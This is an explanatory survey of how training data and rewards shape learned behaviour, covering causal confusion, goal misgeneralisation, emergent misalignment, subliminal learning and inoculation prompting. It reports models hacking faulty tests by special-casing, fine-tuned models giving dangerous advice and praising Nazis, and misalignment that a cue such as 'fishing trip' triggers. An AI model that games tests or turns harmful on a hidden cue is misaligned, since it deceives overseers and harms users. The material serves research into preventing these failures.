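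Their measure of the effect is the share of the possible change that training produced. Suppose a model supports honesty in 60% of conflicts, and training it to be considerate raises this to 70%. The model has gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the effect is 0.25. If the share instead falls to 45%, the model has lost 15 of its 60 points, and the effect is −0.25.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from the untrained models. For each value, they collected responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for that value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should tend to strengthen the other.

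The best predictions based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 means a perfect match in order. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05. No method based on similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty.

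In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar directions were better at returning to those values after the researchers inserted a contrary response into the conversation (correlation 0.43). A developer could use these methods to decide which side effects to test for first. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so the developer still needs to test the trained model in situations that its data did not cover.

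## How can data that looks right teach the wrong behaviour?

Training has side effects partly because examples rarely determine a single rule. Several rules can fit every action in a dataset and disagree only in situations the dataset lacks. Because of this problem, known as underdetermination, a developer can check every example, find nothing wrong, and still train a model that follows the wrong rule.

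### Two cues that almost always agree

Suppose the cleaning robot has to learn from 100 recordings when to wipe a kitchen counter. The person in the recordings wiped whenever there were crumbs. That person also usually switched on the light first, so crumbs and light agree in 98 recordings:

| Crumbs | Light | What the person did | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Wiped | 49 |
| No | Off | Moved on | 49 |
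| Yes | Off | Wiped | 1 |
| No | On | Moved on | 1 |

The rule "wipe when there are crumbs" fits all 100 recordings, and "wipe when the light is on" fits 98. Without the two exceptions, both rules would fit perfectly, and a thousand more recordings like the other 98 would not distinguish between them. The robot would probably learn whichever cue is easier to detect, and a bright lamp is easier to detect than a few crumbs.

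The two exceptions have a large effect on training. Under log loss, the light rule does best by giving a probability of 98% to the action that the light suggests. It then gives the 100 recorded actions a combined probability of 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 1 in 18,000, while the crumb rule can give them a probability of 1. A Bayesian learner that initially favoured the light rule 1,000 to 1 would end up favouring the crumb rule by about 18 to 1.

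A neural network could still follow the light and memorise the two exceptions, perhaps by recognising the tea towel in the picture, so exceptions from several kitchens are more useful than two from the same one. Exceptions are also easy to lose, because a team that deletes unusual records as probable mistakes would delete both.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem, because the light rule is right 98% of the time on new recordings from the same person. But a robot that follows this rule never wipes the counter in a home where it works by daylight.

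### Braking because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, the demonstrator's actions can create misleading cues. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

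Suppose a driving recording has 1,000 frames and five stops of 20 frames each, and the brake light turns on and off one frame after the brake does. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong on the first frame of each stop and on the first frame after it. That makes 10 errors, so the policy is 99% accurate on the recording. But on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

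*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. The light therefore predicts braking in the recordings even though it doesn't influence the driver.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including the hopper and the video game Pong. In the video games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the picture. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But the policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, adding the previous action improved prediction on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score when the policy played the game.

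They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
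| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, and the comparison doesn't show exactly what caused the policy's mistakes. Past observations can also help. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues described earlier, robots with a longer memory did better. A history contains both useful information and traces of previous actions, and testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't show which the policy uses.

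De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs to keep. They train one network with a random selection of inputs switched off each time, so that it learns a policy for every combination. Three inputs, such as pedestrians, speed and the brake light, have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so the method runs the policy with only a small number of them. It records the total reward of each run and uses linear regression to estimate which inputs help. If runs with the brake light visible tend to score badly, the method switches it off.

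On the hopper and MountainCar tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance after tens of runs. In another version, an expert answers questions about the states where the combinations disagree most. This version needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took tens of thousands on the hopper to reach similar rewards. However, this version did not work on the video games.

The method needs inputs that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of MountainCar, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only on tasks where they had planted the misleading cue. The version that uses runs depends on a reliable total reward, so a faulty reward could lead it to select the wrong inputs.

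### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

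This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores badly on the same reward it was trained on. Correcting that reward would not have helped, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same points in every training level.

The agent may still collect some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got them in 55.50%. The trained agent made no effort to reach coins that were out of its way.

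Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels helped further. The replication used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000 exceptions. These exceptions don't have to put the coin in every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere.

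No fixed share of exceptions always works. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then spread the cheese over a larger and larger area around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

In another maze, the agent had to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over colour. A designer who wanted lines would have needed to include red lines that earned a reward or yellow gems that did not.

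It can also be hard to tell which wrong rule an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 runs that got that far. But the part of the system that estimates the value of each position gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. A developer who relied on those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

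### A narrow fault that spreads

Language models can learn rules much broader than their examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security flaws that nobody had asked for, and gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, often worse kinds, it is called emergent misalignment.

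*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users", but the second is less plausible when the user has an innocent reason for wanting the code.

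Other data can have the same effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives risky advice about money, health or extreme sports. In one control condition, a 120-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment rate of 49% on new questions of this kind and 41% on six broader tests, which included questions about its goals and an opportunity to copy itself out of a company's system.

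Harmless examples can also teach the wrong behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. A filter for dangerous content would not have removed any of the unpopular answers.

### Traits in lists of numbers

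Some data gives a human reviewer nothing to object to at all. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
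3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on these sequences.
4. Ask the student about other things, such as its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", and may add cat puns, though the training data never mentions cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later found it in one of Google's small Gemma models.

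Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network. If this is right, the risk depends on the training method as well as the data. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

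### Hacking without any hacks in the data

A filter can fail even when the unwanted behaviour is easy to recognise. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack.

The researchers first generated ten solutions for each problem, using a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. They selected honest solutions, used a language model to check these for remaining hacks, and removed by hand two or three that it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. Finally, they deleted the system prompt from the data and trained GPT-4o-mini on the rest.

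The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. The effect depended on whether the system prompt stayed in the training data:

| Training solutions | System prompt during training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Kept | Lower than before |
| All honest | Deleted | Higher than before |
| All hacks | Kept | Slightly higher than with honest solutions and no prompt |
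| All hacks | Deleted | Highest |

The solutions included the model's reasoning, which may have taught it to hack. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considers adding special conditions to satisfy the faulty tests, then decides to write the correct function first. The code contains no hack, but a model trained on such passages without the original prompt learns to bring up the possibility of hacking without being asked.

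In the experiments on ethical reasons described earlier, Anthropic also deleted an instruction before training, but for a good purpose. In both cases, the model learned to behave more as if the instruction were still there.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, because they expected that a purely subliminal effect would not transfer to a different model. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, hacking was higher than when the prompt was kept during training. They conclude that the visible reasoning explains at least part of the effect.

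One of the two main objections from readers of the post was that the filter might favour problems that are hard to hack, so that the training data contained many cases of talking about hacks without committing one. The researchers replied that choosing from ten attempts largely avoids this. If the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, for example, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is honest.

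Another reader asked for a test with the reasoning removed, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. Without that test, the role of the reasoning remains an inference. The researchers tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Asking for the fault during training

If deleting a request for bad behaviour can make that behaviour a habit, adding one might keep the habit from forming. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training data without changing the responses. Developers then leave the request out when they use the model.

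Tan and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

They suggest that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The log loss for that answer is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training puts much less pressure on the model to make Spanish its default. Capitals remain unexpected, so the model still has to learn them.

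This also explains why the content of the instruction matters. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment in three settings, including insecure code and unpopular tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that described writing code but didn't mention flaws had no such effect. In early tests, Tan and colleagues also found signs that inoculation can reduce subliminal learning.

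Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to training data with flaws like those a faulty reward might encourage. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs, and added instructions asking for such programs. With two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. Training with unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked less well, as did adding a safety instruction only during testing.

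Another of their experiments has the same problem as the robot with crumbs and light. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. Here the training data had no exceptions to separate the cues, but telling the model that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse.

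The method also has practical limits. To write the instruction, the developer must know what the data might wrongly teach, and small changes in wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which teaches it to agree with users who are wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

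They recommend testing instructions on the model before training and choosing one that strongly elicits the fault. How strongly an instruction elicited the fault correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method fails if the model doesn't follow instructions yet, and the protection may weaken over longer training.

#### Side effects on other behaviour

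Inoculation can also suppress habits that the developer wants to keep. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction about Spanish made it harder for GPT-4.1 to learn to write in capitals, though this did not happen with a Qwen model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that such losses are greater when the model trains on every token in the conversation, including the added instruction, than when it trains only on the assistant's responses.

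A model may also become more willing to misbehave on request, as did two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of the two, trained on hacks, also complied more with harmful requests on other subjects. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Good behaviour until a cue appears

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether mixing good examples into the training data removes emergent misalignment or only confines it to certain situations. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish.

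None of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip". The good recipes were inconsistent with the rule "always cause harm", but the training data had no safe fish recipes, so the rule "cause harm when the subject is fish" still fit.

The same thing happened when the good examples were completely different from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions that had nothing to do with programming. In some tests, a system prompt asked for each answer in the form of a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure code:

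| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, the model still showed some misalignment when this cue was present. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, did not remove that misalignment either. Good examples therefore work best when they contain the misleading cue, like the CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place.

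Inoculation has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that restoring the inoculation prompt could bring back the misalignment, and so could harmless prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. They also found that the educational requests in Betley and colleagues' experiment had not fully prevented misalignment, because GPT-4.1 still showed it when a new question mentioned an educational purpose.

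The cue had less effect when the model trained on its own responses or when the training data included reasoning, but some misalignment remained. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models, where the training data is likely to have both features.

O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the inoculation prompt with a newly invented token that no ordinary prompt would resemble. They first trained the model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in the context the token marks but behave well elsewhere. They then included the token in the system prompt while training the model on risky advice. In tests without the token, misalignment was 21% on similar questions and 17% on the broader tests. The 49% and 41% given earlier came from a model trained with the same system prompts but not on the documents.

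The model also kept harmless habits from the risky-advice data, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, did about as well on the broader tests, and preserved the harmless habits better. The new method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the training prompts also brought back some misalignment, even without the special token.

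*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair for already inoculated models. The method collects a model's responses without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same responses when the prompt is present. This targets a cue the developer knows about, so other cues need separate tests.

### What filtering by visible behaviour can ensure

A perfect filter removes every example of the behaviour it targets. Filtering has some value, since GPT-4o-mini hacked less after training on honest solutions with the original prompt kept. Real filters also make mistakes, and one missed two or three hacks among about 150 solutions.

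But even a perfect filter for correct behaviour can't determine which rule a model learns from the examples. It would keep all 100 kitchen recordings, with or without the two exceptions, because every one shows the right action. A model can also learn a wrong rule when the reward is correct, as in CoinRun and in the offline data with a negative bias described earlier. Stating the reasons for an action can help distinguish the intended rule from the others, but the reasoning must also be worth copying.

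Filtering data for visible behaviour also does not remove the influence of how the data was produced. Developers who generate training data with a model should therefore record the prompts they used, including any they later delete, and check the reasoning as well as the final answers.

Teams also need to test the trained model with the suspected cues present. Suppose a cue appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts and makes the model misbehave 25% of the time. A team would need about 12,000 responses to ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only 11 responses if it added the cue to every prompt.

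## When should effort go into the data, and when into the reward?

A developer who filters training data for correct behaviour is using a reward, because the filter scores each example 1 or 0. Cloning the examples that pass is a way of maximising that score. Work on the data and work on the reward therefore overlap, and a team with limited time has to find out whether the data or the reward is limiting its agent's performance.

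### Keeping only the successes

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make this connection exact for tasks that either succeed or fail. Let π₀ be the policy that generated the examples and π the policy after training. R(y) is 1 if response y succeeds and 0 if it fails. The new policy's success rate is

J(π) = Σ π₀(y) × R(y) × π(y) / π₀(y)

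This adds up the probabilities that π gives to successful responses. It writes each one as π₀'s probability times a ratio, because the examples came from π₀, and it assumes that π never gives a response that π₀ couldn't give. The next step, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also sets out, uses the fact that any positive number u is at least 1 + ln u. Applying this to the ratio gives

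J(π) ≥ p₀ + Σ π₀(y) × R(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where p₀ is the success rate of π₀. Training can change only the ln π(y) terms, and these count only for successful responses. Making the right-hand side as large as possible therefore means minimising log loss on the successes, which is behaviour cloning on filtered data.

The bound is close to the true success rate when the policy has changed little. Suppose π₀ succeeds 20% of the time. If training doubles the probability of every successful response, the true success rate is 40% and the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 2, or about 34%. If training multiplies those probabilities by five, the success rate is 100% but the bound is only about 52%. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to keep the bound tighter, and report that this can improve on ordinary fine-tuning with the same curated data.

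Filtering also throws away the failures, which could have shown the model what to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training on successes alone keeps the policy closer to its data, which limits how much it can improve before the team has to generate new responses. *Agent Q* (2024) reported that such methods tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, particularly in reasoning.

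The filter also affects which problems the model learns from, and it leaves out any problem the model never solves. If a model attempts two problems 100 times each, and solves the first 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time, the filtered data will contain about 90 solutions to the first and one to the second.

A faulty filter does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy programming problem honestly in 50% of attempts and tricks the tests in 1%. About 2% of the solutions that pass are hacks. If it solves a hard problem honestly in only 0.1% of attempts and still tricks the tests in 1%, about 91% of the solutions that pass are hacks. Training the model to imitate those solutions would teach it to hack, even without reinforcement learning.

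People also filter demonstrations, in effect, when they write or choose them by hand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) treats human selection as the reward function of supervised fine-tuning, in which every selected example has equal weight.

### Working backwards from demonstrations to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Unlike a copied policy, a reward can score situations that the demonstrators never met, and an agent can use it to search for better behaviour. But many rewards explain the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any set of demonstrations, because it makes every policy equally good.

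Researchers exclude that answer by assuming that people choose better actions more often. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people choose as the best policy under a KL penalty does, so an action's probability is proportional to its default probability multiplied by exp(reward / β). Suppose a person would by default wipe the counter or move on equally often, but wipes it 88% of the time. The ratio of 88 to 12 is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2, so the reward for wiping must be about 2β higher than the reward for moving on. If β is 1, the rewards could be 2 and 0, or 102 and 100. If β is 0.5, they could be 1 and 0.

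Fixing β and the reward for one action determines these numbers, but it doesn't show why the person wiped the counter. In the previous section's kitchen recordings, crumbs and a lit lamp nearly always appeared together, so a reward for removing crumbs and a reward for wiping under a lit lamp fit almost all of the recordings equally well. The two rewards favour different actions in daylight. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity as cloning unless the designer adds information, for instance by allowing only rewards that depend on crumbs, spills and battery use. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, every pattern of choices has a reward that reproduces it exactly, and fitting that reward achieves the same thing as cloning.

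The model also assumes that the designer knows every action the person could have taken. If the person didn't mop because the mop was in a locked cupboard, a learner that doesn't know this will conclude that the person dislikes mopping.

### Joining parts of different recordings

Cloning mostly reproduces the demonstrator's limits. It can remove some random mistakes, since a robot that picks the most common action in each state will ignore an error that occurs only one time in ten. But it can't identify a rarely chosen action as better, because it doesn't use the outcomes of the actions.

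Offline reinforcement learning can combine parts of different recordings into a sequence that no single recording shows, which researchers call stitching. Suppose a cleaning robot has two recordings. In the first, it drives from its charger to the kitchen and then knocks over a vase. In the second, it starts in the bedroom, drives to the same spot in the kitchen and wipes the counter. A filter that keeps only successful runs deletes the first recording, which is the only example of how to get from the charger to the kitchen. An offline learner keeps both. It gives the spot in the kitchen a high value because of the second recording, then passes that value back to the steps leading from the charger.

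Earlier studies disagreed about whether offline reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning works better in practice. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) looked for the conditions that favour each method. They prove that when the data comes from a perfect expert, no method can improve on cloning's worst-case error without further assumptions, because the data doesn't show what to do in states the expert never reached.

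One such assumption is that only a few states are critical. In a wide hall, many directions lead to the door, and offline reinforcement learning can learn from the rewards that any of them will do, while cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact choice. At a narrow doorway, which is a critical state, only one direction works, and the two methods do equally well. Offline reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage in houses with large rooms and few doorways, but not along a cliff edge where every step matters. It can also do better when the agent starts from different places than the expert did.

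Imperfect data can give a pessimistic learner a larger advantage over cloning. Kumar and colleagues consider a noisy expert whose recordings still cover everything the best policy often does. Their error bound for the learner trained on these recordings grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning a perfect expert grows in proportion to the length. Both bounds assume that a run's total reward has a fixed limit, as when a robot either succeeds or fails.

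They tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks with CQL, one of the offline algorithms described earlier. The noisy data included failed attempts, and each method received the same amount of data:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
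| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Failures were useful here because a correct reward identified them as failures. Tuning also mattered, though it needed no new trials. Without it, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Even with tuning, CQL succeeded less often than cloning when it learned from human demonstrations of opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%). The Meta-World experiments described earlier, published a year later, also had mixed results, even with the true reward.

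### Results that nobody can demonstrate

People can often check a result that they couldn't produce themselves. An engineer can time a program without knowing how to make it faster, and a reward based on the timing lets an agent look for a faster program than anyone has demonstrated. But the agent will also find ways to score well that the engineer didn't intend.

A common response is iterative reward design, in which the designer writes a reward, trains a policy on it, checks what the policy does, and revises the reward. Language models can now do much of this work. In one example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid has to push a package gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical feedback, produced a policy that threw the package there. Lee and colleagues' system splits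 the instruction into subtasks, analyses videos of each trained policy to describe what went wrong, and rewrites the reward code. Its policy pushed the package as instructed.

On four whole-body tasks, the new system's policies followed instructions better than Eureka's and had similar success rates. However, a language model judged how well the policies followed instructions, so it could have missed some of the same faults as the language model that designed the rewards.

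*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods and tests 30 separate design choices. Only four clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the version of the policy that scored highest during training. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

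Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained policies. On simple arm tasks, their judgement of whether the robot had completed the task agreed fairly well with the benchmark's score (correlation 0.78), but on humanoid tasks the correlation was only 0.26. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers considered all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, which earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

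There were only two raters, but the hand-written policies show directly that the reward was faulty. Video alone wouldn't show the force on the patient's arm, so a designer who revises rewards by watching video also needs to measure it. The raters also agreed less about whether a movement was natural than about whether the task was complete, so it may be better to use demonstrations to teach the manner of a movement and a reward for the result.

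Iteration also requires many trials. On the humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues trained 40 policies for 10 million steps each, with eight policies in each of five rounds. Running that many trials is practical in a simulator but not with patients.

### Good responses that are too rare to find

A better reward can't help a language model that almost never produces a good response. The simplest way to use a reward is Best-of-N, in which the model generates N responses and a scorer picks the best. If each response has a 1% chance of being good, the probability that 100 responses include at least one good one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the chance is 0.01%, that probability falls to 1%, and the model must generate 10,000 responses to bring it back to 63%.

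Block et al. measure this with a coverage profile. For a given N, the profile is the share of a desired policy's responses that the policy gives at least N times as often as the model does. These responses will probably not appear in N samples from the model. Block et al. prove that a small share is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Unlike the ratio C* from the first section, which depends only on the worst-covered case, the profile reflects how many cases are badly covered.

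A model's average performance can be a poor guide to its coverage. Suppose one model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving 90% of problems and a 0.01% chance of solving the rest, while another has a 5% chance on every problem. On a single attempt, the first model is right 18% of the time and the second 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves about 90% of the problems and the second about 99%. Log loss can also be a poor guide. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Block and his co-authors, the distance between the model and its data kept shrinking during training, while coverage sometimes got worse.

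Researchers think coverage is necessary for reinforcement learning. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt. If all of them fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With 16 responses per prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15% if each has a 1% chance of success, but only 0.16% if each has a 0.01% chance. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the dataset alone determines coverage, as *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes, so a team can add examples of a response that the model would never have found.

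The same calculation applies to hacks. A hack with a 0.01% chance of appearing in any one response will appear in 1% of sets of 100 responses and in 63% of sets of 10,000. A team that generates more responses to make up for poor coverage will therefore also find more of its reward's errors. Demonstrations can raise the probability of good responses without generating these extra responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that methods like DPO need the base policy to cover every response that any policy might give. RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the base policy, because its KL penalty applies to the responses that the model generates during training.

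Suppose a base policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people prefer A to B. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A policy that gives A 67% of the time and B 33% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97%. The data doesn't rule out C, but a KL penalty does.

### Changing the data and the reward under fixed conditions

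Few experiments change the data and the reward separately while keeping everything else the same. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, come close. They had AI agents develop better ways to select training examples, design a reward and order the training problems. The agents could see results on one set of tests, and the researchers evaluated the final choice on others. The table shows averages over four of these other mathematics tests when three lines of research ran in parallel. The model made several attempts at each problem:

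| Training | At least one correct answer | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning | | |
| Random examples | 59.7% | 43.6% |
| Selected examples | 63.7% | 44.9% |
| Model with 0.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | | |
| Reward for correct answers, random order | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| Redesigned reward, random order | 15.5% | 7.2% |
| Reward for correct answers, planned order | 14.4% | 7.9% |

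The gain from selecting examples can't be compared with the other two because it came from a different model and training method. The last two rows share a model, a pool of problems and a baseline. The redesigned reward gave credit for good reasoning as well as correct answers, and the model solved a wider range of problems but was right slightly less often. The planned order, a change to the data, improved both measures. With a single line of research, however, the redesigned reward also improved both. These differences are small, and the model could solve almost none of the harder problems, so the experiment doesn't establish that either approach is better.

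It gives clearer evidence that choosing data can lead to a problem much like reward hacking. In the later part of the search for better examples, the average score on the tests that the agents could see rose from 47.8% to 54.4%. On a similar competition that they couldn't see, the average score peaked at 46.7% and then fell to 41.1%, still above the 33.3% for random examples. The agents were choosing data to maximise a proxy score. A team that selects data by repeated testing therefore needs a separate test that it doesn't use for selection.

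#### Generalisation and forgetting

Researchers also dispute whether supervised fine-tuning generalises worse than reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) argues that it does, and attributes this to a hidden reward. Reinforcement learning changes a model in proportion to the reward of the responses it generates. Supervised fine-tuning does the same, but as if each demonstrated response had a reward of 1 divided by its current probability. Training can therefore push the model hard towards unlikely examples. A demonstration with a probability of 1% counts as if its reward were 100, compared with 2 for one with a probability of 50%.

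*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability, and reports that this outperforms ordinary fine-tuning on several difficult mathematics, programming and image tests. But this weighting reduces the effect of demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability, which may be the most useful ones when the model's coverage is poor.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO and disputes the view that fine-tuning inherently generalises worse. "Generalisation" can also mean different things. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses tests outside the training task to measure general abilities from pre-training that the fine-tuning did not target. A model could learn to handle new versions of a puzzle and still forget how to translate, so a team needs to test both new versions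 of the training task and unrelated abilities.

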